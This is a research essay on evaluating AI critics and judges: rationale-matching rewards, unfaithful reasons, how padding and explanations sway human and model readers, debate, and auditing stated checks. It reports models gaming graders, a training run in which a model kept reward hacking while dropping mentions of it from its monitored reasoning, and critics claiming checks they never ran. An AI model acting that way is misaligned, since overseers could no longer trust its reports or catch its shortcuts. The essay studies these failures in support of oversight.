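Private reasoning had mixed effects. Lai and colleagues write that models which reason before answering have markedly lower spurious correctness than their non-thinking versions, and for most of the pairs they tested that's right. DeepSeek-V3.2 is an exception on all three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3:

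| Model | Correct verdicts, without → with thinking | Spurious correctness, without → with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.5% → 76.0% | 20.5% → 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% → 79.9% | 15.7% → 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8% → 72.5% | 44.8% → 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9% → 77.5% | 24.9% → 29.5% |

With thinking, GPT-5 gave better reasons and slightly worse verdicts, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did the reverse. These models are all old now, and the thinking and non-thinking versions of a model may differ in more than how long they reason. But the table is further evidence that you can't reliably infer the quality of a judge's reasons from its accuracy or from how long it thought.

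All of these figures depend heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. It was also the best judge by far, with spurious correctness of 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and below 2% on the other two benchmarks. It may be the best, but the test favors any judge that gives reasons similar to Gemini 3 Pro's. That includes the models Lai and colleagues trained on reference reasons, since Gemini 3 Pro wrote those too.

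For two of the benchmarks, the reference reasons are themselves post-hoc rationalisations. Those benchmarks supply only the correct label, so Gemini 3 Pro was told which answer was better and then explained why. HelpSteer3's references are more trustworthy because Gemini 3 Pro combined reasons that people had already given. Lai and colleagues also compared its grading with human annotators' and found it reliable. That supports its matching of reasons to references, but doesn't address how the references were produced.

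Length could also affect the measure. The grader checks whether the judge mentioned the decisive points, and a judge that lists more points, relevant or not, is more likely to include them.

### Matching one reason at a time

Researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team dealt with that problem more carefully. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split the reasons that human annotators had given for their preferences into short separate points, such as "Response A exceeds 100 characters". The AI judge lists its own reasons in order of importance, and another model matches the two lists. Each reason can be matched only once, so a judge can't write "A ignores the instructions" and get credit for three different human points. The score, which they call rationale consistency, is the average of

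total value of the matches / number of human reasons

where a full match is worth 1 and a partial one less. Every judge also has to list the same number of reasons, for example five. Without that limit, a judge could raise its score by listing twenty and hitting more of the human points by luck.

In the main example, a user asks for ads for "Tips" that are at most 100 characters long and convey the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress. The human experts preferred Response B and made four points. Response A never uses the name, adds unsuitable hashtags and exceeds the character limit, while B leaves out "in advance". OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose B. o3's explanation included three of the four points, which gave it a score of 75%. o3-mini's included none of them and cited B's emoji and clear labels as strengths.

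o3-mini's most telling reason concerns the character limit. It credited B with respecting the limit because B's heading says "Under 100 Characters", and faulted A for not mentioning a character count, evidently without counting anything itself. The check was worth doing, since the first ad in A has 95 characters without its hashtags and 119 with them. Like the critic in the pens problem, o3-mini copied a claim, but here the claim happened to support the right verdict.

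Across the benchmark, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. Changing the model that did the matching barely affected the scores, so they depend less on the particular grader than Lai and colleagues' scores might. Wang and colleagues call the o3-mini pattern "deceptive alignment", which is an unfortunate choice because the term usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals, and nothing in the example suggests pretence.

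The measure counts only how many of the annotators' reasons the judge recovers. An invented reason takes up one of the judge's five places but carries no further penalty, so a judge with three matching reasons and two false ones scores the same as a judge with three matching reasons and two trivial ones. A judge also gets no credit for identifying a real fault that the annotators missed.

In training, Wang and colleagues dropped the fixed number of reasons. They multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for the list, which is

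sum of the precision at each matching place / number of human reasons

where the precision at a place is the share of reasons up to that point that match. Suppose that there are four human reasons, and the judge lists two reasons that both match. It earns (1/1 + 2/2) / 4 = 0.5. If it adds nine irrelevant reasons at the end, it still earns 0.5. If it then adds a twelfth that matches, it earns (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/12) / 4 ≈ 0.56. Putting irrelevant reasons first would lower the reward, but putting them last never does. So this rule teaches a judge to start with its best reasons and gives it no incentive to stop. A test that asks for exactly five reasons wouldn't reveal the habit.

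Rationale consistency had declined under verdict-only training, but the combined reward raised it from 25% to 37%. Verdicts also improved, scoring 3 and 7 percentage points higher than under verdict-only training on two hard benchmarks.

### Good reasons that didn't produce the verdict

Meta-verification, spurious correctness and rationale consistency all compare the critic's written reasons with the work being critiqued or with someone else's reasons. Reasons that pass these checks are good ones, but they may have played no part in the critic's verdict.

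Researchers in this area often use "faithful" for something else. Shao and colleagues say that meta-verification makes the critic's identification of issues more faithful, by which they mean that the issues exist. That aim can even conflict with an honest account of how the critic decided. Take the judge that preferred the sympathetic answer, and suppose that either the bullet points or the sympathy could have decided its verdict:

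| What decided the verdict | Reason the judge gives | Faithful? | Reward for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | Bullet points | Yes | 0 |
| Bullet points | Sympathy | No | 1 |
| Sympathy | Sympathy | Yes | 1 |
| Sympathy | Bullet points | No | 0 |

The reward can't distinguish the second judge from the third. Worse, the first judge honestly reports a bad reason and would get a higher reward by lying. Lai and colleagues would count this as spurious correctness, yet the first judge's explanation may be the most useful in the table, because an overseer can learn from it that the judge favors bullet points and allow for that.

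The first judge can earn the reward either by starting to weigh sympathy or by still favoring bullet points while writing about sympathy. The verdict part of the reward puts some pressure on the judge to change what it relies on, because a judge that follows bullet points will be wrong when the worse answer has them. But when the better answer has them, the judge can earn the reward by changing only what it writes.

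There is some evidence that judges' bad reasons do reflect what drives their verdicts. Lai and colleagues compared two judges with nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 but very different rates of spurious correctness. RRM-32B had 74.7% accuracy and 59.0% spurious correctness, while the untrained Qwen3-14B had 74.1% and 40.0%. They used each judge to supply the rewards for training the same small model. The rewards rose steadily in both cases, but while the model kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge, its performance collapsed with RRM-32B. This suggests that it had learned to produce surface features that RRM-32B rewarded instead of better answers.

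If RRM-32B's explanations had been unrelated to its verdicts, we would have no particular reason to expect bad explanations to go with exploitable verdicts. This is only one comparison, and the two judges differ in many ways. But Lai and colleagues also found that small models improved more under judges trained on reasons than under judges trained on verdicts alone. Training on reasons therefore seems to change what the judge relies on as well as what it writes, though not necessarily to the same degree.

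How easily a critic can fake a reason depends on the task. Unless it guesses, a critic has to do the subtraction somewhere to report that 288 − 35 is 253 and not 263. To name the exact step where a difficult proof fails, it has to find that step. In mathematics, rewarding correct and specific reasons therefore comes close to rewarding checks the critic performed, even though its verdict may not have come from those checks. But after only skimming the prompt, any fluent model can claim that one answer shows more empathy than another, and it can probably predict that a grader will approve.

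### Penalising what a model writes

Google has described a training run in which a model learned to change its text but not its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for reward hacking, which means satisfying the grader without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

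Over the course of the run, features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone monitoring the reasoning for such words would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If we treat the 26% as a rise in the number of shortcuts, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones fell from about 89 to about 80. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts in some form, so the much larger fall in hacking terms probably means that it used fewer of those terms each time it mentioned one.

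In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the text, rather than some other effect of training, most likely caused the decline in the other run. But this was a small run that wasn't part of any released model, and Google presents the result as an estimate of the effect. Cheng also notes that Gemini models are unusually good at controlling what appears in their reasoning, so other models might be slower to learn to leave out mentions of hacking.

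Google and Anthropic have both accidentally trained against a model's chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents at Anthropic, which affected models including Claude Opus 4. Google cites its own accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

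Google's run penalized the private reasoning of a model that was doing tasks, not reviewing someone else's work. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* separates rewards that depend only on a model's final output from those that depend only on its chain of thought. Shao and colleagues' meta-verification is the first kind, since it grades the critic's final response. In this respect it is less dangerous than Google's mistake. A critic trained this way has no direct incentive to hide anything in its private reasoning, so a developer who reads that reasoning might still find the bullet points there.

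But these methods grade the critique itself, which is what the overseer reads. Google's penalty discouraged the model from mentioning a shortcut. A reward for matching reasons likewise discourages a judge from admitting that it likes bullet points, or a critic from writing "I rejected this because 23.9 pens per school can't be right" when the grader expects it to cite the faulty subtraction. A critic can come under this pressure without anyone making a mistake, and Google's run shows that a model under such pressure can stop admitting to the shortcut while still using it.

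How often critics respond that way is unknown, because none of the projects that rewarded reasons counted shortcuts separately from mentions of them, as Google did. The risk is probably small for a critic of proofs, which usually has to find the error to describe it. It could be considerable for judges of essays, advice or research reports, because they can learn which reasons graders reward without learning to base their verdicts on those reasons. If the graders also reward thoroughness, the reasons will be long.

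## How length affects the people and models who read critiques

A critic that has learned to write many reasons can mislead an overseer only if the overseer trusts a critique more for having more reasons. This is hard to test with ordinary critiques, because longer ones often do contain more information, and readers may be right to trust them more. A cleaner experiment is to lengthen a critique without adding information, then measure what readers think of it.

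### Ten padded peer reviews

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, ran this experiment on human critiques at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. They took one review of each of ten submitted papers and lengthened it by hand. They turned the heading of each text box into an opening sentence, copied the summary into the sections on strengths and weaknesses, restated the multiple-choice ratings in words, and pasted in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

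A critic could pad the short critique of the pens problem ("288 − 35 is 253, not 263. Reject.") in the same way. The critic might restate the problem, summarise the solution's three steps and add "My overall recommendation for this solution is to reject it", without doing any further checking.

The evaluators were 458 people who had reviewed other papers at the conference or supervised reviewers there. Each received one of the ten papers with either the original or the padded review, chosen at random. They rated the review's overall quality on a seven-point scale and four specific qualities on five-point scales. Padding raised every rating:

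| Rating | Average gain from padding | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (7 points) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Coverage (5 points) | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Constructiveness (5 points) | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Substantiation (5 points) | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Understanding of the paper (5 points) | 0.25 | 0.57 |

To calculate the effect measure, the researchers compared every rating of a padded review with every rating of the original version. Each comparison counts as 1 if the padded review scored higher, 0.5 if the two tied and 0 if the original scored higher. The measure is the average of these values, which is the chance that a padded review outscores the original, with ties broken at random. A value of 0.5 means that padding makes no difference. A result of 0.64 could arise if the padded review scored higher in 50% of the comparisons, tied in 28% and scored lower in 22%. Padding raised the average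 overall score from 3.73 to 4.29, but many evaluators scored a padded review no higher than others scored the original.

The gain in coverage is the easiest to understand, because evaluators had to say whether the review covered all the required aspects, and a review with a full paragraph in every box looks as if it does. The gain in substantiation is more worrying for overseers, because evaluators thought the padded review supported its judgements better, although the padding added no support.

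Padding raised the overall score by 0.58 among ordinary reviewers and by 0.39 among the 124 evaluators who had supervised reviewers, but the second group was too small to show whether padding affects supervisors less.

The trial is strong evidence that length makes people rate a critique more highly, and weaker evidence that it makes them believe the verdict. Evaluators rated the review and didn't decide whether the paper was sound. They knew they were in a study, and nothing depended on their ratings. They also hadn't reviewed the paper themselves, which makes them less expert than its reviewers but more like an overseer who reads a critique partly to avoid reading the work.

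Length may also matter less than whether readers like the verdict. In a separate analysis, Goldberg and colleagues compared authors' ratings of reviews of their own papers. They paired reviews of the same paper that were similar in length and rated about equally by other people. Authors scored the review that recommended acceptance 1.41 points higher than the one that recommended rejection, a difference about two and a half times the effect of padding. A programmer who wants to merge a code change is in much the same position as those authors.

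### Longer explanations from AI systems

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports the best experiment on the length of AI explanations. It measured confidence directly, by showing people a question and a model's response and asking them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. The 179 participants in the part that varied length saw three kinds of response. One gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", in about nine words. A short explanation had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and a long one had 64 to 115.

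Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC of their ratings was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is guessing. In a companion experiment that drew on the same questions, the models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong that participants didn't get from the longer explanations.

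These explanations are closer to real critiques than the padded peer reviews, because the long versions added reasons, not just repetition. However, most participants lacked the expertise to answer the questions alone, so they could do little with the extra reasons. An expert might have used the same text to find mistakes. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are also old, though the result is more about the readers than the models.

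A few words about uncertainty helped more than extra length. People trusted an answer much less when it began "I am not sure". To simulate a model that expresses its doubts accurately, the researchers then kept only the ratings in which the model's phrase matched its internal confidence. Those ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than ratings of the models' ordinary explanations. A critic would help an overseer more by writing "I am not sure about the second step" only when it had reason to doubt that step than by writing another paragraph.

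### When more confidence is justified

A reader who becomes more confident after reading a long critique may be right to do so, depending on whether the critic writes long critiques more often when the work is sound.

Suppose that a critic reviews 100 proofs, of which 60 are sound and 40 are flawed. It accepts all the sound ones and 20 of the flawed ones. An overseer who knows only that the critic accepted a proof should be 60/80, or 75%, confident in it. Suppose also that half of the 80 acceptances are long. Here are two ways in which the long ones could be distributed:

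| Why some acceptances are long | Long acceptances of sound proofs | Long acceptances of flawed proofs | Justified confidence, long | Justified confidence, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic could check more of the proof | 36 | 4 | 90% | 60% |
| The critic padded at random | 30 | 10 | 75% | 75% |

An overseer who raises their confidence that a proof is correct from 75% to 90% after seeing a long acceptance is exactly right about the first critic. With the second critic, the same overseer expects 4 of the 40 proofs with long acceptances to be flawed, but 10 are.

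The general rule is

odds of soundness after a long acceptance = odds after any acceptance × Pr(long | sound and accepted) / Pr(long | flawed and accepted)

For the first critic this is 3 × 0.6/0.2 = 9, or nine sound proofs for every flawed one. For the second it is 3 × 0.5/0.5 = 3, so the length leaves the odds unchanged. The ratio multiplying the 3 can also fall below 1. The AI security reviewers described earlier typically wrote more about changes whose flaws they missed, so a long review should have made their overseer less confident.

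This ratio describes how the critic behaves over many cases, so an overseer can't estimate it from a single critique. To estimate it, someone has to compare the critic's long and short critiques with the truth.

The results from Steyvers and colleagues resemble the padding row, because extra length raised confidence without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations already overestimated the models, which were right on only 50% to 55% of the questions the researchers selected. The added confidence therefore wasn't correcting excessive doubt.

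There is also evidence that readers respond to substance. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older experiment in which medical journal editors rated reviews of an invented manuscript with known flaws. The ratings were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws each review reported. So a reader can reward both padding and real findings, possibly in the same review.

### Explanations that are convincing and wrong

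Confidence matters most when the AI is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to decide whether tricky claims were true. One group had no help. The others read ten relevant Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict, both the passages and the explanation, or ChatGPT's arguments for both sides.

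With no help, people were right 59% of the time. With ChatGPT's explanation they were right 74% of the time, and with the passages 73%. The explanations were also much faster to use, at about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But the averages hide a large difference between claims that ChatGPT got right and claims that it got wrong:

| What people read | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
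|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT arguing both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who read none. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they didn't notice much difference.

These figures also show why people might rationally keep using such explanations. If the rates in the table stayed the same, ChatGPT's explanations would be better than no help whenever it was right more than 35% of the time, and better than the Wikipedia passages only if it was right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so its explanations did slightly better than the passages. An overseer whose critic was right less than about 70% of the time would do better to read the sources, although readers would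 presumably grow more suspicious of a critic that was usually wrong.

Si and colleagues didn't vary the length of the explanations, but in one condition people also read a second explanation that argued for the opposite side. This made them less reliant on ChatGPT's mistakes. It also made them less accurate when ChatGPT was right, because they had to choose between two fluent arguments. The position the extra text argues for therefore seems to matter more than its length.

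Explanations can raise confidence even when they barely help people understand the model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. Once they could also read GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700.

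This task bears on faithfulness more directly than most, because an accurate account of why a model gave one answer should help people predict its next one. Explanations sometimes helped, as when they stated a general criterion that participants could apply to the follow-up question. In other cases, participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that made no difference to the model's next answer.

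The explanations always came in the second phase, so familiarity with the task may account for some of the added confidence. Hong and Roth also didn't compare long explanations with short ones for human readers. They had AI judges make similar predictions, and step-by-step reasoning helped these judges no more than justifications written after the answer.

### Evidence that length makes little difference to people

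A larger experiment found that people are less inclined to ask follow-up questions when an AI explains its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and an AI's answer to each, which was wrong half the time. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. People agreed more with the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions most people get wrong. When a wrong answer came without an explanation or sources, people said in 65% of cases that they would probably ask a follow-up question. With an explanation, this fell to 28%.

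Losing interest in asking questions could be worse for an overseer than becoming slightly more confident. A critique's value depends partly on what the overseer does next, and an explanation that seems to settle the matter can stop them from looking at the work.

But once an explanation is there, making it longer may not add much. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* compared no reasoning, brief reasoning and extensive reasoning, and is the most direct evidence against the premise that readers credit length. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports how often people's final decisions agreed with the AI:

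| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People had no extra information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| People knew something the AI didn't | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

Showing some reasoning raised agreement, even when participants knew that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information. Extensive reasoning didn't raise agreement any more than brief reasoning did.

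This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, which asked for a probability. Someone can go from 70% to 80% confident in an answer without changing their decision. Agreement near 90% also leaves little room for a rise, though that can't explain the second row. Together, the experiments give good evidence that length affects how people rate a critique and how confident they feel, but much less evidence that it changes what they decide.

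Longer explanations also give careful readers more chances to catch a mistake. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one wrong explanation said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million and about 430 million. Those figures make Brazil's share about half, so the explanation exposed an error that a bare "yes" would have hidden. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Only three explanations had contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. But Si and colleagues also found that when people weren't misled by a wrong ChatGPT explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself.

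The copying critique of the pens problem would be easier to catch if it were longer and included a check of the subtraction. "The subtraction gives 263, as stated" shows a skimming reader no sign of the error. If the critic had also written "adding back the 35 damaged pens gives 298", the reader could see that this doesn't match the original 288.

Missing checks are much harder to see. In an experiment in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read flawed chains of reasoning, and those who trusted and agreed with the model more detected fewer errors. This correlation could mean that trust makes people careless, or simply that people who miss an error have no reason to lose trust. Participants were also poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because readers supply those steps themselves. If so, readers would also supply the missing check when a long critique covers every line except the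 faulty one.

### When the reader is another model

AI models now read a lot of reasoning on people's behalf. They grade critiques in training, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does, and judge work that no person reads. If length or fluency biases their judgments, that bias can spread into the training of the next model.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked AI judges whether answers to questions were right, with and without the reasoning that the answering model had written. The reasoning came from solvers, not critics, but the judge's position is similar to that of an overseer reading a critique. These are some of the results for factual questions:

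| Judge | Model that answered | Judge accepts: answer only → with reasoning | Judge is right: answer only → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 58.2% → 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B | 44.0% → 41.2% | 74.0% → 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 43.0% → 18.8% | 75.8% → 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.8% → 91.6% | 88.0% → 51.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48.8% → 69.8% | 90.0% → 55.8% |

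Only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right, yet the weak judge accepted 88% of them after reading the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same kind of reasoning to find mistakes and became more accurate.

That advantage disappeared when the reasoning came from a stronger model. About 54% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were wrong. GPT-4o accepted roughly 17% of these wrong answers when it didn't see the reasoning and 87% when it did. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible even when it leads to a wrong answer. A judge that evaluates weak critics accurately may therefore be easy to mislead once the critics improve.

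In mathematics, this effect can easily be mistaken for better judging. On easy school problems, reading the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%. But 94% of the answers were right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done about as well. On harder problems, where half the answers were right, reading the reasoning lowered the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-14B from 80.0% to 56.4%.

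The judges in this study are older models that had to reply with a single word, without reasoning first. A judge that could work through the problem might be harder to mislead. The study also compared reasoning with no reasoning, so it did not test whether the length of the reasoning matters.

In one test, the researchers lengthened the reasoning with four true but irrelevant statements, such as the temperature at which water freezes, and nearly all the judges became less trusting. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the start of the reasoning, and to 39.2% when they came at the end. This isn't good judgement, since the statements have no bearing on whether the answer is right.

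So models don't simply rate longer critiques higher. The padding that impressed the conference evaluators stayed on the subject, as did the redundant text that swayed the small judges in the summary experiments. Extra text probably persuades readers when it looks like more attention to the work and puts them off when it is obviously filler.

### A defence, a critique and a rebuttal

Extra text can also come from someone with a reason to disagree. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had strong models write programs or solve visual puzzles, and weaker models judge whether the answers were right. The judge saw the answer alone, or the answer with its author's defence of it, or the answer with one critique by a separate copy of the strong model. In a full debate, it also saw two rounds of further argument between the author and the critic.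 These were the judges' error rates:

| Judge | Task | Answer alone | With a defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 24.2% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 37.0% | 30.3% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 21.7% | 19.5% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 16.7% | 18.1% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Programs | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.6% | 22.4% |

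Reading a single critique removed 45% to 62% of the errors that the first three judges made when they saw only the answer. This is the best evidence in this area that reading a critique can greatly improve a judgement. The rest of the debate made the text much longer but had almost no further effect.

The author's defence both informed and persuaded Claude Opus 4.5, which was judging puzzle answers. Without the defence, the model wrongly rejected a right answer in 21.0% of cases and wrongly accepted a wrong one in 16.0%. After it read the defence, wrong rejections fell to 2.5% and wrong acceptances rose to 27.7%. It made fewer mistakes overall, so its greater willingness to accept was partly justified. But if accepting a flawed answer does much more harm than rejecting a good one, as it would for a proof or a security patch, the defence made it a worse judge.

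Reading the additional argument in the later rounds made Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, accept more often but hardly changed its total error rate. It changed 104 rejections to acceptances and only 28 acceptances to rejections. Wrong acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9%, while wrong rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5%.

Elasky and colleagues offer two reasons why the critique helped some judges and not others. In the three critic-judge pairs where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge tended to repeat the critique instead of testing it. gpt-oss-20B did some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with a critique to read. Because both conditions were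 missing together, and in only two pairs, the study can't show which matters more.

These figures on checking come from Claude Opus, which read the judges' responses and labelled what each judge had done. No person verified its labels, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

One of the labels covers a mistake that human overseers could also easily make, which is tracing only the test cases that the program's author or the critic supplied. Judges had done this in 35% to 70% of the times they accepted a faulty program, depending on the judge and the format. An author naturally presents cases that the program handles, so passing them is little evidence that it handles others. A longer transcript with more worked examples would give such a judge more to confirm without testing the program more rigorously.

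On one tree-construction problem, the Qwen3.5-35B judge saw only the program. It traced the problem's three examples and one trivial case, then accepted the program, which failed six of its ten tests. When the judge also read a debate in which the critic pointed out that the program used the wrong lower limit, it made up a new test case and found the fault.

On another problem, the gpt-oss-20B judge received equally useful criticism but still accepted an incorrect program, with a stated confidence of 0.99. The critic had correctly pointed out that the program fails when the input is zero. The judge replied with a table of checks, in which it wrongly claimed that the program has a special rule for zero and prints the right answer.

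## How to audit whether a stated check was performed

Running the program with an input of zero would have exposed that judge's table of checks in a second. An auditor can test most stated checks in a similar way. The first step is to list each check stated in the critique and the trace it should have left, which the auditor can then use to choose a test.

Take a version of the pens solution that gets 264 from 288 − 35 and so gives each school 24 pens. A critic reviews it and writes:

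> I recomputed every line of this solution. I ran the calculation in Python, which gave 24 pens per school. I considered other readings of the problem and found none that would change the answer. Everything looks rigorous, so I accept the solution.

| Stated check | Trace it should leave | Test to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed every line | A result for each line, in the critique or the private reasoning | Redo the lines |
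| Ran the calculation in Python and got 24 | A record of the code and its output | Compare with the tool log, or run the code |
| Considered other readings | Perhaps a passage of private reasoning | Ask a second reviewer for other readings |

The table has no row for "Everything looks rigorous" because nothing could confirm or contradict it. An auditor should give such sentences no weight, however many a critique contains.

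A long critique may contain too many checks to test them all, but testing a random sample can catch a critic that invented many of them. If a critic states 40 checks and invented 8, a random sample of 10 will include at least one invented check 92% of the time. If it invented only 2, the chance falls to 44%, so the auditor should also test any check that would change the decision if it were false.

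The right test depends on what the auditor wants to know:

| Test | What it can prove | What it can't prove | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the calculation or code | The stated result is right or wrong | The critic got the result by checking | Seconds for arithmetic, far more for a formal proof |
| Compare with tool logs | A claimed run did or didn't happen | The critic understood or used the output | Little, if someone kept the logs |
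| Plant errors | How often the critic misses errors of that kind | The critic performed a check in one particular critique | Dozens or hundreds of extra reviews |
| Change one written result | The verdict depends on that result | The critic worked the result out | Editing access and about a hundred short runs |
| Read internal states | The model holds information it didn't write down | The verdict used that information | Access to activations, specialists and labelled examples |
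| Ask a second reviewer | Specific faults that someone can then confirm | The critic did what a sentence describes | Extra model runs and time spent on false alarms |

### Replaying calculations and code

Running the pens calculation in Python gives 23, not 24, so the critic's sentence is false. The result doesn't show whether the critic ran nothing, ran different code or misreported the output.

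If the replay had matched, it would have shown that the stated result was right, but not that the critic had performed the check, since the critic could have copied the result. Whether the critic performed it matters a lot to someone deciding whether to trust its future critiques, but hardly at all to an overseer who cares only about the work, because the overseer has now performed the check.

The auditor should work out the result before looking at the critic's version, since it is easy to agree with a number already on the page. The auditor should run any code with the same inputs and software versions as the original run, in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage anything.

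### Machine-checked proofs

For mathematics, the most thorough replay uses a proof assistant such as Lean. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the theorem. According to lecture notes from MIT, the kernel is the only component anyone has to trust. A language model can write the proof by any method, because the kernel will reject a step that doesn't follow.

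Formal proof checking makes it almost irrelevant who performed which check. If a critic writes "I verified every step" and the formal proof passes, the kernel has verified every step whether or not the critic did. But the kernel checks the formal statement, which may differ from the statement in the paper.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, explains this problem with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The formal statement is that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3,

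*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

This statement is false in Lean, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but nobody can prove it. Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous, because a theorem that has them applies to nothing, yet Lean will accept a valid proof of it.

In OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics papers, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" could have wrongly assumed that it did.

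A few days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena said the necessary tests had still not been done systematically, but saw no reason to expect them to fail.

Comparing the statements is usually easy for someone who knows Lean, but not always. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with its statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

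Someone also has to run the checker. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own machine ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of code. The author declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

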